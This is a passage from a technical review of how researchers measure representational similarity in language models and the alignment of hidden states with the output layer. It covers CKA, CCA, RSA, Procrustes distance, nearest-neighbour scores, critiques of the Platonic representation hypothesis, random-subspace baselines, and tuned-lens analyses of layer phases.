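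Neither result shows how much of the difference is due to the training method. Two models whose hidden states differ by a rotation can make the same predictions and still have a cosine similarity near zero. Ordinary training from two random starting points might also produce a barrier. Shivagunde and colleagues ran each method once at each size, so they had no second ordinary run to compare against. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations, is better suited here. The models also differ by this measure, most of all in the middle layers, and the differences grow late in training.

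Fira, a low-rank training method, has the lowest perplexity at every model size, but CoLA, another low-rank method, does better in several groups of tasks at the two larger sizes. Adding geometric measures to the loss does seem to improve predictions of performance on other tasks slightly. Shivagunde and colleagues used 90 checkpoints to predict the average score on 11 tasks from the validation loss, from eight geometric and spectral measures, or from both. They fitted the predictor with one model size or one training method left out, then tested it on the checkpoints they had left out.

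| Predictor | Correlation, new model size | Correlation, new training method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

Even the small gain from adding geometry is probably overestimated. The eight measures were chosen because each correlated with task scores in the same direction at all three sizes, so the selection had already used scores from the data that was later held out.

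Kulkarni and colleagues found that, across 108 models, the loss on text like the training data predicted the loss on other kinds of text much better than the unembedding's effective rank did, but it did not reliably predict the loss after fine-tuning.

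## Measures of similarity between two sets of representations

The individual entries of one model's hidden state have no counterparts in another model's, and the two models may differ in width. Researchers therefore give both models the same texts and check whether the models' representations of those texts are arranged in the same way. Several scores measure this similarity, and they differ in which changes to the arrangement they ignore and in whether they mainly reflect its overall layout or the close neighbours of each text.

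### Linear CKA step by step

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the most common of these scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to match up the layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which older scores could not do reliably. CKA compares a matrix X of one model's hidden states with a matrix Y of the other's. Each matrix has one row per text, and its average row is subtracted from every row.

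The first step is to multiply X by its own transpose. The result, XXᵀ, is an n × n matrix whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of the vectors for texts i and j. YYᵀ is the corresponding matrix for the second model. The two matrices have the same size even if the models have different widths.

The second step is to multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large when pairs of texts with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. It equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, and computing it this way is quicker when there are more texts than dimensions.

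This sum grows with the lengths of the vectors, so the last step divides it by what each model gives when compared with itself:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The linear CKA score between two tables of representations, X and Y, is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if no direction in X correlates with any direction in Y. Kernel versions of CKA replace the dot product with another function, such as one that decreases with distance.

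Rotating either set of representations or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage because gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the representations vary more. But it can be misleading for questions about prediction. The stretch by diag(10, 1) in the discussion of the loss curve left every prediction unchanged, yet the CKA between the original and stretched hidden states is only 0.71.

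CKA also weights directions very unevenly. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the covariance eigenvalues of the two clouds, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation across texts between the coordinate on axis i of one and axis j of the other, then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

Suppose two models share one direction of variance 100, so that every text has the same coordinate along it in both. Each model also has ten directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with anything in the other. Only the shared direction adds to the numerator of CKA, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 10 × 1² = 10,010, so CKA is about 0.999.

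Suppose both unembeddings use only the ten narrow directions. The models' predictions are then unrelated, although their CKA is almost perfect. If the representations had matched in all eleven directions, CKA would have been only 0.001 higher. Variance in real hidden states can be even more concentrated, since massive activations sometimes put over 99% of it in one direction.

### Four alternatives

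Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in X and the direction in Y along which the texts' coordinates correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Correlations don't depend on scale, so a direction with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the score, so it is 1 for the stretched model above. In the worked example, the score is 1/11, or about 0.09.

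The same invariance makes CCA useless when there are few texts. Once a model has as many dimensions as there are texts, some combination of its coordinates can reproduce any pattern of values across them. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score with this invariance then gives the same result for all such representations. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions with the least variance, but its result can depend heavily on the cutoff. In the worked example, keeping 90% of the variance leaves only the shared direction and gives a score of 1. Keeping 99% leaves ten directions and gives a score of 0.1.

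Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it lists the distance between the representations of every pair of texts (499,500 distances for 1,000 texts), then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists. With Euclidean distances, the score doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling, or anything else that keeps the distances in the same order. Some researchers instead define distance as one minus the correlation between two vectors' entries, and rotation can then change the score because correlation subtracts each vector's average entry. RSA mostly reflects the global layout, since every pair counts equally and few pairs are close neighbours.

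Procrustes distance rotates one cloud onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Procrustes distance is a global measure that is unaffected by rotations and reflections, but it is affected by scaling unless researchers first scale both sets of representations to the same size. It sums singular values, whereas the numerator of CKA sums their squares, so directions with little variance count for more than they do in CKA.

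The mutual nearest neighbours score, the most local of the scores, is the average share of each text's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. It stays the same under any change that preserves each text's set of neighbours. In the worked example, with 1,000 normally distributed points and k = 10, most neighbours would differ, because many points lie close together along the shared axis and the ten unshared directions determine which of them are nearest.

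| Score | Changes that leave it the same | Structure it weighs | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | global, mostly the widest directions | 0.999 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | global, all directions equally | 0.09 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | rotation, scaling, anything that keeps the order of distances | global | close to 1 |
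| Procrustes, as 1 − distance / ‖Y‖ | rotation | global | 0.57 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | anything that keeps the neighbour sets | local if k is a small share of n | low |

### Few texts and many dimensions

Developers sometimes use CKA as a fingerprint to check whether someone has copied and modified their model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this is by comparing two unrelated sets of 200 random 8,192-dimensional vectors, and found a CKA of 0.976.

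The cause is the diagonal of the two tables. A random vector of this size has a dot product of about 8,192 with itself, but typically only about 90, positive or negative, with another random vector. Both tables are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and so they match. For two unrelated clouds that are equally wide in all d directions, adding up these terms gives

CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

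This is 0.976 for the case Tang and colleagues tested, and still 0.21 for 15,000 texts and a width of 4,096. When the variance is uneven, the participation ratio replaces d, so the inflation depends on how evenly the variance of the hidden states is spread across directions and can differ between two models of the same width.

Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the remaining terms for centring. This reduces the score for the random vectors from 0.976 to 0.001.

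A debiased score can still be high for models with no common origin. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When they gave the same architectures random weights, the average was still 0.46. Untrained networks probably score this high because they all receive the same questions, and even random layers tend to turn similar inputs into similar vectors.

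A debiased CKA of 0.69 is high compared with the value of about 0 expected for shuffled texts, but less impressive compared with the values for untrained networks. Debiased CKA is also a poor way to identify related models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known use of these scores is to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

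The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from comparing language models with vision models. The language models processed 1,024 captions from Wikipedia, and the vision models processed the matching images. The paper measures similarity by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 and reports the best score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. Better language models had higher scores, even though they had not been trained on images.

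Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models and corrected it for two kinds of inflation. The first is the effect of width described above, which favours large models because they are usually wider. To remove it, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, recompute the score, and repeat this several hundred times. The value that only 5% of the scores exceed becomes a threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

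calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. This works for any score with a known maximum, and for CKA it closely matches the debiased version.

Searching over layers causes the second kind of inflation. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers. If the models were unrelated, about 29 of them would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. If the scores were also independent and normally distributed, the highest score would on average be about three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

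Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers of a model, recompute the scores for all 576 pairs of layers, and keep only the largest. They repeat this to estimate how large the best score tends to be when there is no relationship, and compare the observed best score with that distribution. Calibrating each pair separately would not be enough, because the researcher would still be picking the highest of 576 scores, which could be high by chance.

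They then correlated each score with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global scores mostly disappears, but the local scores still show theirs in full. All 204 pairs of models remain significantly similar by both kinds of score, so vision and language models share some global structure. The results don't support the claim that they share more of it as language models improve. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

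They also conclude that models do not converge on how close those neighbours are, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from a version of CKA that, at its narrowest setting, gives almost no weight to any pair of items and so can't detect agreement about distances. Its kernel is exp(−distance² / 2σ²). For vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is typical of an image and its nearest neighbour in this collection, the kernel's value at σ = 0.1 is about two billionths.

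### How local the agreement is

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to the item being compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more images and captions to the collection so that the ten nearest neighbours were closer matches. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but the two models agree on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still score between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

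If k is kept at 1% of the collection, the score between vision and language models stays stable as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. If so, the local agreement that survived calibration is fairly coarse. The link with capability also depends on k. With a million items, it disappears at k = 10 and returns when k is 1% of the collection.

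They also compared global scores on photographs from ImageNet. The CKA between vision and language models is 83–92% of its value between vision models, but for RSA the figure is only 51–58%. Three directions carry 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. This is a milder version of the worked example, in which the models agree on a few wide directions and differ on many narrow ones.

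Whether the trend continues in newer models depends on the captions and on how one measures capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average does. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) also found a fairly weak trend on those captions, with a correlation of 0.46 between alignment and scores on the MMLU exam questions. The correlation rises to 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and is still 0.59 after another model shortens those captions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than length.

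Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between language models' alignment with images and their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Alignment seems to correlate with knowledge of the world rather than with general capability.

### Captions as noisy observations

Two people who describe the same photograph will mention different things. A language model's vector for a caption therefore reflects both the scene and one person's choice of words. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two by using several captions per image. If differences in wording are unrelated from one caption to the next, the measured CKA is a product:

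measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

The corrected CKA compares the average vectors that each model would give a scene over many captions or views. Let B be the covariance of the average text vectors across scenes, and W the covariance of the differences between captions of the same scene. The text reliability of a single caption is ‖B‖ / ‖B + W‖. Averaging r captions replaces W with W / r, so two captions per scene are enough to predict the effect of averaging more. On 5,000 video clips, the predictions for 6, 12 and 18 captions were within 0.004 of the measured CKA on average. A similar test on photographs failed the tolerance that Kutlu had set in advance, because its margin of error was too wide.

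The correction changes which models look best aligned with DINOv2, a vision model. On the video clips, MiniLM, a 22-million-parameter model for comparing sentences, has a raw CKA of 0.268, compared with 0.171 for Pythia-6.9B. After correction, Pythia-6.9B scores higher, at 0.546 compared with 0.516 for MiniLM. MiniLM had the higher raw score because it gives similar vectors to different captions of the same clip. Raw alignment also falls as Pythia models get larger, and a drop in text reliability accounts for nearly all of that decline.

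The information treated as noise here helps a model predict the next token. To continue a caption, a model must represent its exact wording, including details unrelated to the scene. Pythia's falling reliability may mean that the larger models represent wording in more detail, which would help them predict the next token. The correction suits a comparison with images, but it removes some information that a comparison based on next-token prediction should keep.

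Shared wording also inflates the measured similarity between language models. On photographs, the median CKA between two language models is 0.574 when they are given the same caption and 0.193 when they are given different captions of the same photograph. Much of the similarity between language models on ordinary text may therefore come from the identical wording of their inputs.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

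Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed CKA on the hidden state of the last input token, before the models began to answer.

The models are more alike on problems that most of them fail (0.897) than on problems that most of them solve (0.830). Mutual nearest neighbours show the same pattern, and so does CKA when two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters are added. If models became similar by representing the world correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems that most of them solve. By subject, the gap is clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where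 similarity is 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. CKA averages 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode problems similarly and then work on them differently. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which CKA is 0.944 in the middle layers and still 0.917 in the deep ones.

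Their third test is causal. A probe trained to predict whether one model answers correctly is right 66% of the time on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions this kind of probe uses, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that models share information about correctness but do not use it. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how hard a problem looks. Removing that information would probably not change which answer a model gives, even if the model uses it for something else.

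Usama and Chang's comparison with untrained networks contradicts the fingerprinting study by Tang and colleagues, which found that training makes models more alike. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training appears to make models less alike. They do not report debiasing their scores, and bias could inflate the figure for random networks if those networks' hidden states are more spread out. Bias can't be the whole explanation, because random networks also score higher on mutual nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), a measure much less sensitive to width. The two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

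The study gives good reason not to treat a high CKA as proof that models reason the same way, but it is weaker evidence that their reasoning differs, because it doesn't compare the steps they take to reach their answers.

### Similarity and next-token prediction

None of the scores in the table above involves the unembedding, so two models with the same hidden states would count as identical under all of them, even if their predictions depended on different axes of those states, as in the earlier two-token example.

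If all the canonical correlations between two models' representations are close to 1, and there are many more texts than dimensions, then a linear probe can recover nearly the same information from either model. For example, if a probe can tell from one model's representations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, it should be possible with the other's too. A high CKA is weaker evidence of this, because it may reflect only the directions with the most variance. Those can be the directions that matter least to a model's performance. When Li and colleagues removed them, accuracy on science questions barely changed.

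Which layers are most similar across models depends on the similarity score. Herbst and colleagues compared layers using nearest neighbours and found that the best match with a vision model never involved the final layer. For Qwen3-8B, it was layer 30 of 36. Kutlu used CKA and found the best raw match in the last layer of every model trained to predict the next token.

Alignment with images is somewhat related to skill at prediction. Koepke and colleagues found that the original trend partly extends to newer models when they measured capability by loss on Wikipedia text, but not when they measured it by tests of reasoning. But a model can align well with images without learning to predict the next token. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model to predict the representation of one description of a scene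 from another description. The model has 109 million parameters and aligns with image models better than every language model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters. On the same text, this kind of training needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment.

They also prove that models trained this way on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. There is no such guarantee for next-token prediction, and a language model has to represent many things about a text that no image contains. A low similarity score between a language model and a vision model is therefore not evidence that the language model's hidden states are badly organised for predicting text.

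## Alignment between hidden states and the output layer

Unlike similarity scores, measures of readout alignment include the unembedding. For most of them, the researcher picks a readout subspace, calculates how much of a representation or weight change falls inside it, and compares the result with that for random subspaces of the same dimension.

### What a random subspace captures

The usual readout subspace is the span of the unembedding's k leading singular directions, the ones it amplifies most. (Xu's finding that the least amplified directions matter out of proportion to their size challenges this choice.) If the rows of X are vectors and P projects each row onto the subspace, then

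share = ‖XP‖² / ‖X‖²

For a centred activation matrix, this is the share of the variance that lies in the subspace.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared coordinates of a vector of length one sum to one. Along randomly chosen axes, each of the d squares therefore averages 1/d, so the chance level for a k-dimensional subspace is k/d. For 50 of 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, so a share of 5% is about four times the chance level.

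Individual random subspaces deviate from this average, and how far depends on the spectrum of the hidden states. If k and the participation ratio PR are both much smaller than d, the standard deviation of the share is approximately

√(2k / PR) / d

With k = 50 and d = 4,096, it is 0.24 percentage points for a cloud with a participation ratio of 1 and 0.024 for one with a participation ratio of 100.

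Many papers report a z-score, which is the measured score minus the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. If the readout subspace captures 1.5% of the variance in each of these clouds, z is about 1.1 for the first and 11 for the second. The degree of alignment is the same in both, but only the second z-score is high enough to rule out chance.

A high z therefore doesn't imply a large effect. If random scores average 0.25 with a spread of 0.005, a score of 0.30 gives z = 10, although it is only 0.05 above chance. If the spread is 0.05 instead, a score of 0.60 gives z = 7, although it is seven times as far above chance.

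A high z-score against a random baseline doesn't imply that a model has learned anything. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) sorted the coordinates of the residual stream into groups with correlated activations, then tested whether these groups explained more of how each layer transforms its input than random groups of the same sizes. The highest scores came from OLMo 3 7B before any training, with a median z of 19.2 across its layers. Random baselines can also undermine a result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) used random directions and obtained results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on how models represent concepts.

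### Subspace PGA

In May 2026, Xu introduced Subspace PGA, which tests whether the distances between a layer's hidden states align more with the unembedding's readout subspace than with random subspaces of the same size. Xu applied it to seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. All ten had alignment well beyond chance in at least one layer, with the highest z-score in each model ranging from 9 to 24.

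During training, the late layers of models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lose their alignment with the output layer even as the loss keeps improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more stay aligned throughout. Xu attributes the difference to limited capacity. In the small models, a few dominant directions move away from those the unembedding uses, and removing these dominant directions restores the alignment. Xu concludes that they mask the predictive structure without destroying it.

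A numerical example shows how masking could work. Suppose a readout subspace contains a quarter of the dimensions and 40 of 100 units of variance, so it holds 40% of the variance, compared with 25% expected by chance. If the variance along one direction outside the subspace then grows from 10 units to 910, the subspace's share falls to 4%, although nothing inside it has changed. Excluding that direction, the share is 40 out of 90 units, or 44%.

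The evidence for hidden structure is that the remaining variance is aligned with the subspace more than chance would predict. An increase in the subspace's share of variance is not enough, because removing a direction outside the subspace always raises that share. Removing a dominant direction also raises the participation ratio, which narrows the spread of random scores. If Subspace PGA behaves like a share of variance, this narrower spread would also raise z, so the size of the recovery is hard to judge from z.

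It is also uncertain whether width is the cause. The threshold falls between Pythia-410M (width 1,024) and Pythia-1B (width 2,048), but the larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than width. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect the unembedding's effective rank among models of the same size. Some of the apparent effect of scale could therefore come from training settings that suit large models better than small ones. Training several models of each width with different settings would help separate the effects of width and training settings.

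Godey and colleagues found that the small Pythia models are also the ones whose loss eventually stops improving. If both findings are right, alignment must begin to fall before the loss stops improving.

A rewritten version has replaced the original Subspace PGA paper at the same address on the preprint server arXiv. The new version, dated November 4, 2026, has a different title and measure. It is Xu's study of the unembedding's smallest singular directions, and its main text does not mention Subspace PGA. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier results, and the original abstract is still on the website of the machine learning conference ICML.

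### Where training changes the weights

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) applied the same design to weights, examining how fine-tuning on supervised examples or preference data changes a model's matrices. They distinguish the query and key matrices, which read from the residual stream, from the attention-output and second feed-forward matrices, which write to it.

They compare each weight change with two subspaces of 50 dimensions. The prediction subspace contains the unembedding's leading singular directions, and the input subspace contains the principal directions of the hidden states that enter the layer. Their measure, the relative subspace fraction, divides the share of the change's squared entries that lies in a subspace by the chance level:

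relative subspace fraction = share / (k / d)

A value of 1 is what a random orientation would give. The averages below cover 14 comparisons between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, except that the last row covers 12:

| Matrices changed | Input subspace | Prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Attention-output and second feed-forward | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Value and first feed-forward | 1.36 | 1.06 |

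Changes to the query and key matrices are clearly enriched in the input subspace, at 1.22 to 3.14 times the level expected by chance. Changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream are close to random relative to the prediction subspace, at 1.03 to 1.21 times chance. Even the largest average, 2.08 times chance, is a modest effect, because it accounts for only 2.5% of the change in a model of width 4,096.

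The ratio's maximum also depends on the model's width. A change that lies entirely in the subspace scores 82 at a width of 4,096 but 20 at a width of 1,024. The 14 comparisons aren't independent either, since they involve only seven base models. The query and key changes favour the input subspace in all seven.

Ruscio and Thompson explain the asymmetry by looking at how gradients form. For a matrix with input a and output y, each token contributes

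δaᵀ

to the gradient, where δ describes how the loss changes with y. A query matrix takes a from the residual stream, so its gradient is always a combination of the hidden states it reads. Those hidden states vary most along the principal input directions, whatever the training objective. An output matrix writes y to the residual stream, so the directions of its changes come from δ.

At the unembedding, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is a combination of the unembedding's rows. These rows span far more than 50 directions, and the intervening layers transform the gradient during backpropagation, so it may not lie in the prediction subspace when it reaches an earlier matrix.

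They tested this account by continuing to train Pythia-410M from the same starting point with next-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. After 128 steps, changes to the query and key matrices had a relative subspace fraction in the input subspace of 6.91 for next-token prediction, 3.52 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.74 for DPO. Changes to the output matrices had a relative subspace fraction in the prediction subspace of 1.42 for all three. The 6.91 is probably inflated because that run trained on the same text collection used to compute the input subspace.

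The optimiser, Adam, weakens the pattern. Under next-token prediction, the raw gradients of the query and key matrices score 10.0. Randomly re-pairing the tokens' inputs and error signals only lowers the score to 9.8, so the inputs largely determine the gradient's direction. Adam's steps score only 5.9 because Adam rescales individual weights, which moves the update away from the dominant input directions.

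Gradients can be concentrated in a few directions without those directions aligning closely with the output layer. During supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-1B, 50 of 2,048 directions account for 55–59% of the variance of the gradients that reach the output matrices. The average squared cosine between those directions and the prediction subspace is only 0.026–0.029, compared with 0.024 expected by chance.

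### When the output matrices align

The output matrices align with the prediction subspace at one stage of pretraining. Ruscio and Thompson recomputed this subspace at successive saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The output matrices' relative subspace fraction was 1.00 at step 16 and still only 1.05 at step 256. It peaked at 2.52 at step 1,000, then declined to 1.30 by the end of training at step 143,000. The peak corresponds to about 12% of the squared weights and the final value to about 6%, compared with 4.9% expected by chance.

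The gradients start to align before the weights do. Their average squared cosine with the prediction subspace is near the chance level of 0.049 at step 64, reaches 0.078 at step 256 and peaks at 0.242 at step 1,000. This order is consistent with aligned gradients producing aligned weights. Weight alignment also rises and then falls in two larger models, where the relative subspace fraction ends at 1.03 in OLMo-2-1B and about 1.2 in Amber-7B.

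The share can fall even if the model keeps the early alignment, because later training can add weight in other directions. The changes between successive checkpoints follow the same rise and fall, which suggests that later updates mostly point in those other directions.

The prediction subspace also moves. Its overlap with the subspace at initialisation drops to 0.149 by step 1,000 and 0.135 by the end of training, so most of the movement away from the starting point happens early. The subspace could still keep changing after step 1,000, because two subspaces can be equally far from a third and still differ from each other. He and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's final unembedding decodes step-1,000 hidden states differently from the unembedding of that step, which suggests that some readout directions keep changing.

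These results are compatible with Xu's claim that wide models keep their alignment, because hidden states depend on the inputs as well as on the weights. Ruscio and Thompson also measured hidden states directly. At the middle layer of several transformers trained to predict the next token, 15–16% of the hidden states' squared length lies in the prediction subspace, compared with 1.6% in an untrained transformer, which is close to the chance level for its width.

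That comparison gives an effect size, which a z-score does not, and shows that the transformer design alone does not produce the alignment. But the 15–16% is a share of squared length, so massive activations that happen to lie partly in the prediction subspace could account for much of it.

Successful next-token prediction does not require this alignment either. Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention, learns from the same objective, but its hidden states have only 1.0% of their squared length in the prediction subspace, no more than expected by chance. This result suggests that architecture also matters, although Ruscio and Thompson describe the alignment as specific to this kind of training.

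### Testing directions inside and outside the subspace

To test whether these directions affect predictions, Ruscio and Thompson edited the output matrices of Pythia-410M. They averaged the unembedding rows of a group of target words, such as the names of capital cities, and halved the component of each matrix's output along that average. The target words' log-probability fell by 3.8 to 4.1, roughly a fifty-fold drop in probability. Random edits of the same size changed it by only 0.02 to 0.03.

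Random directions inside the prediction subspace also had almost no effect on the target words, changing their average log-probability by at most 0.02. A direction can therefore lie in the subspace and still have little effect on a particular prediction. The average direction for the target words lies only partly in the subspace, which contains 48% of its squared length.

Applying only the part inside the 50 leading directions lowered the targets' log-probability by 3.0 to 3.6, but it also doubled or tripled perplexity on ordinary text. Applying only the part outside them lowered the log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 without measurably affecting perplexity. Many predictions seem to share the 50 leading directions, while directions outside them allow more selective control over particular words. A direction can therefore score low in this subspace and still be useful to the readout.

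The evidence for this interpretation is limited because the size-matched edits cover only 60 prompts in one small model. In larger models, a simpler edit lowered the targets' log-probability by about 2 to 3 in most cases. It had almost no effect in a preference-trained version of OLMo-2-7B, and Ruscio and Thompson found no clear explanation for this exception.

They also fine-tuned a model by training small matrices added to one group of weights at a time. Training only the output matrices lowered the loss by 0.244, almost as much as training all groups together (0.248). But these changes scored only 1.14 to 1.15 in the prediction subspace. Most of the useful learning evidently took place outside it, so an update can matter even when its orientation relative to the leading readout directions is nearly random.

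*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares weights with individual words instead of a subspace. It finds the highest cosine similarity between each column of the matrices that write to the residual stream and any row of the unembedding. The chance level is 0.143, well above zero, because even a random direction is fairly close to its best match among tens of thousands of words.

In a model with the common GELU activation function, the typical column exceeds chance only in the last third of the layers, by 0.005 to 0.006. In a version with a sigmoid function, the margin is 0.026 to 0.031. The hidden state that enters the final normalisation scores 0.249. Its alignment with particular words therefore comes mostly from how the layers combine their columns, not from columns that each represent a word.

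### Reading through the remaining layers

Intermediate hidden states pass through later layers before reaching the output layer, which complicates all these measures. Those later layers can move information from a direction the output layer does not use to one it does.

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated how a small change to an early hidden state alters the final one. They used Jacobians, matrices that describe how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input, and multiplied those of successive layers to get the combined response. For all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the product has an effective rank of 6.7, computed from squared singular values, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone.

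Small changes at the start of the model thus reach the end mainly along a few directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole product falls from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so training creates most of the narrowing. But Fernando and Guitchounts calculated these responses one token at a time, without the surrounding text, so the product leaves out the information that attention moves between positions. It also stops at the final hidden state, so its dominant directions are the ones the layers amplify most, which may not be the ones the unembedding uses.

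Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, instead learned a correction for each layer. Their method builds on the tuned lens, which adjusts an intermediate hidden state before applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

corrected state = (I + A)h + b

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the resulting next-token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. When A and b are zero, the method reduces to the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues trained these lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

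They then decompose A into singular directions and define the layer's readout subspace as the k input directions with the largest singular values. To compare neighbouring layers, they find the closest pairs of directions, one from each subspace, and average the cosines of the angles within each pair. The average is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

This similarity rises over the first layers, stays fairly level, and falls towards the end, which gives three phases:

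| Phase | Average share of depth | Trained lens matches the final top token | Logit lens matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | rises from about 20% to 35% of positions | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | rises further | 30–50% |

Lombardo and colleagues interpret the early phase as proposing several candidate tokens, the middle phase as selecting one, and the late phase as converting it into a form the unembedding can use. The effective rank of the hidden states rises in the early phase and then levels off. In the late phase, the layers' additions to the residual stream grow up to tenfold and concentrate in fewer directions. In deeper models, most of the extra layers fall in the middle phase.

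The gap between the two lenses is the strongest part of this evidence. It is consistent with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding that a classifier can decode answers well before the logit lens can.

It is less certain that the first layers already encode candidates for the next token. A trained lens can itself learn common word pairs, such as "of the", so it could predict the next token from a hidden state that encodes little more than the current token. As a control, training a lens on the input embeddings alone would show how much of the early accuracy comes from such pairs.

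The definition of the subspace is also a problem, because the singular values of A measure how strongly the lens changes the hidden state. A's leading directions can therefore miss a direction that matters greatly for the prediction if the unembedding already decodes it correctly. Near the output, less correction is needed, so A should shrink towards zero. Its leading directions may then become unstable, which could contribute to the falling similarity in the late phase.

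Interpreting the similarity score also requires a chance level, which is above zero and increases with k. For random subspaces in a wide model, the average cosine is about 0.08 when k is 1% of the width, 0.27 at 10% and 0.64 at 50%. The similarity profile has the same general shape at every k that Lombardo and colleagues tried, so its rise and fall are more informative than its height.

The method places one boundary in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases, even for a profile without sharp transitions. The boundaries are fairly stable across values of k, but the middle phase's share of depth varies between models, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

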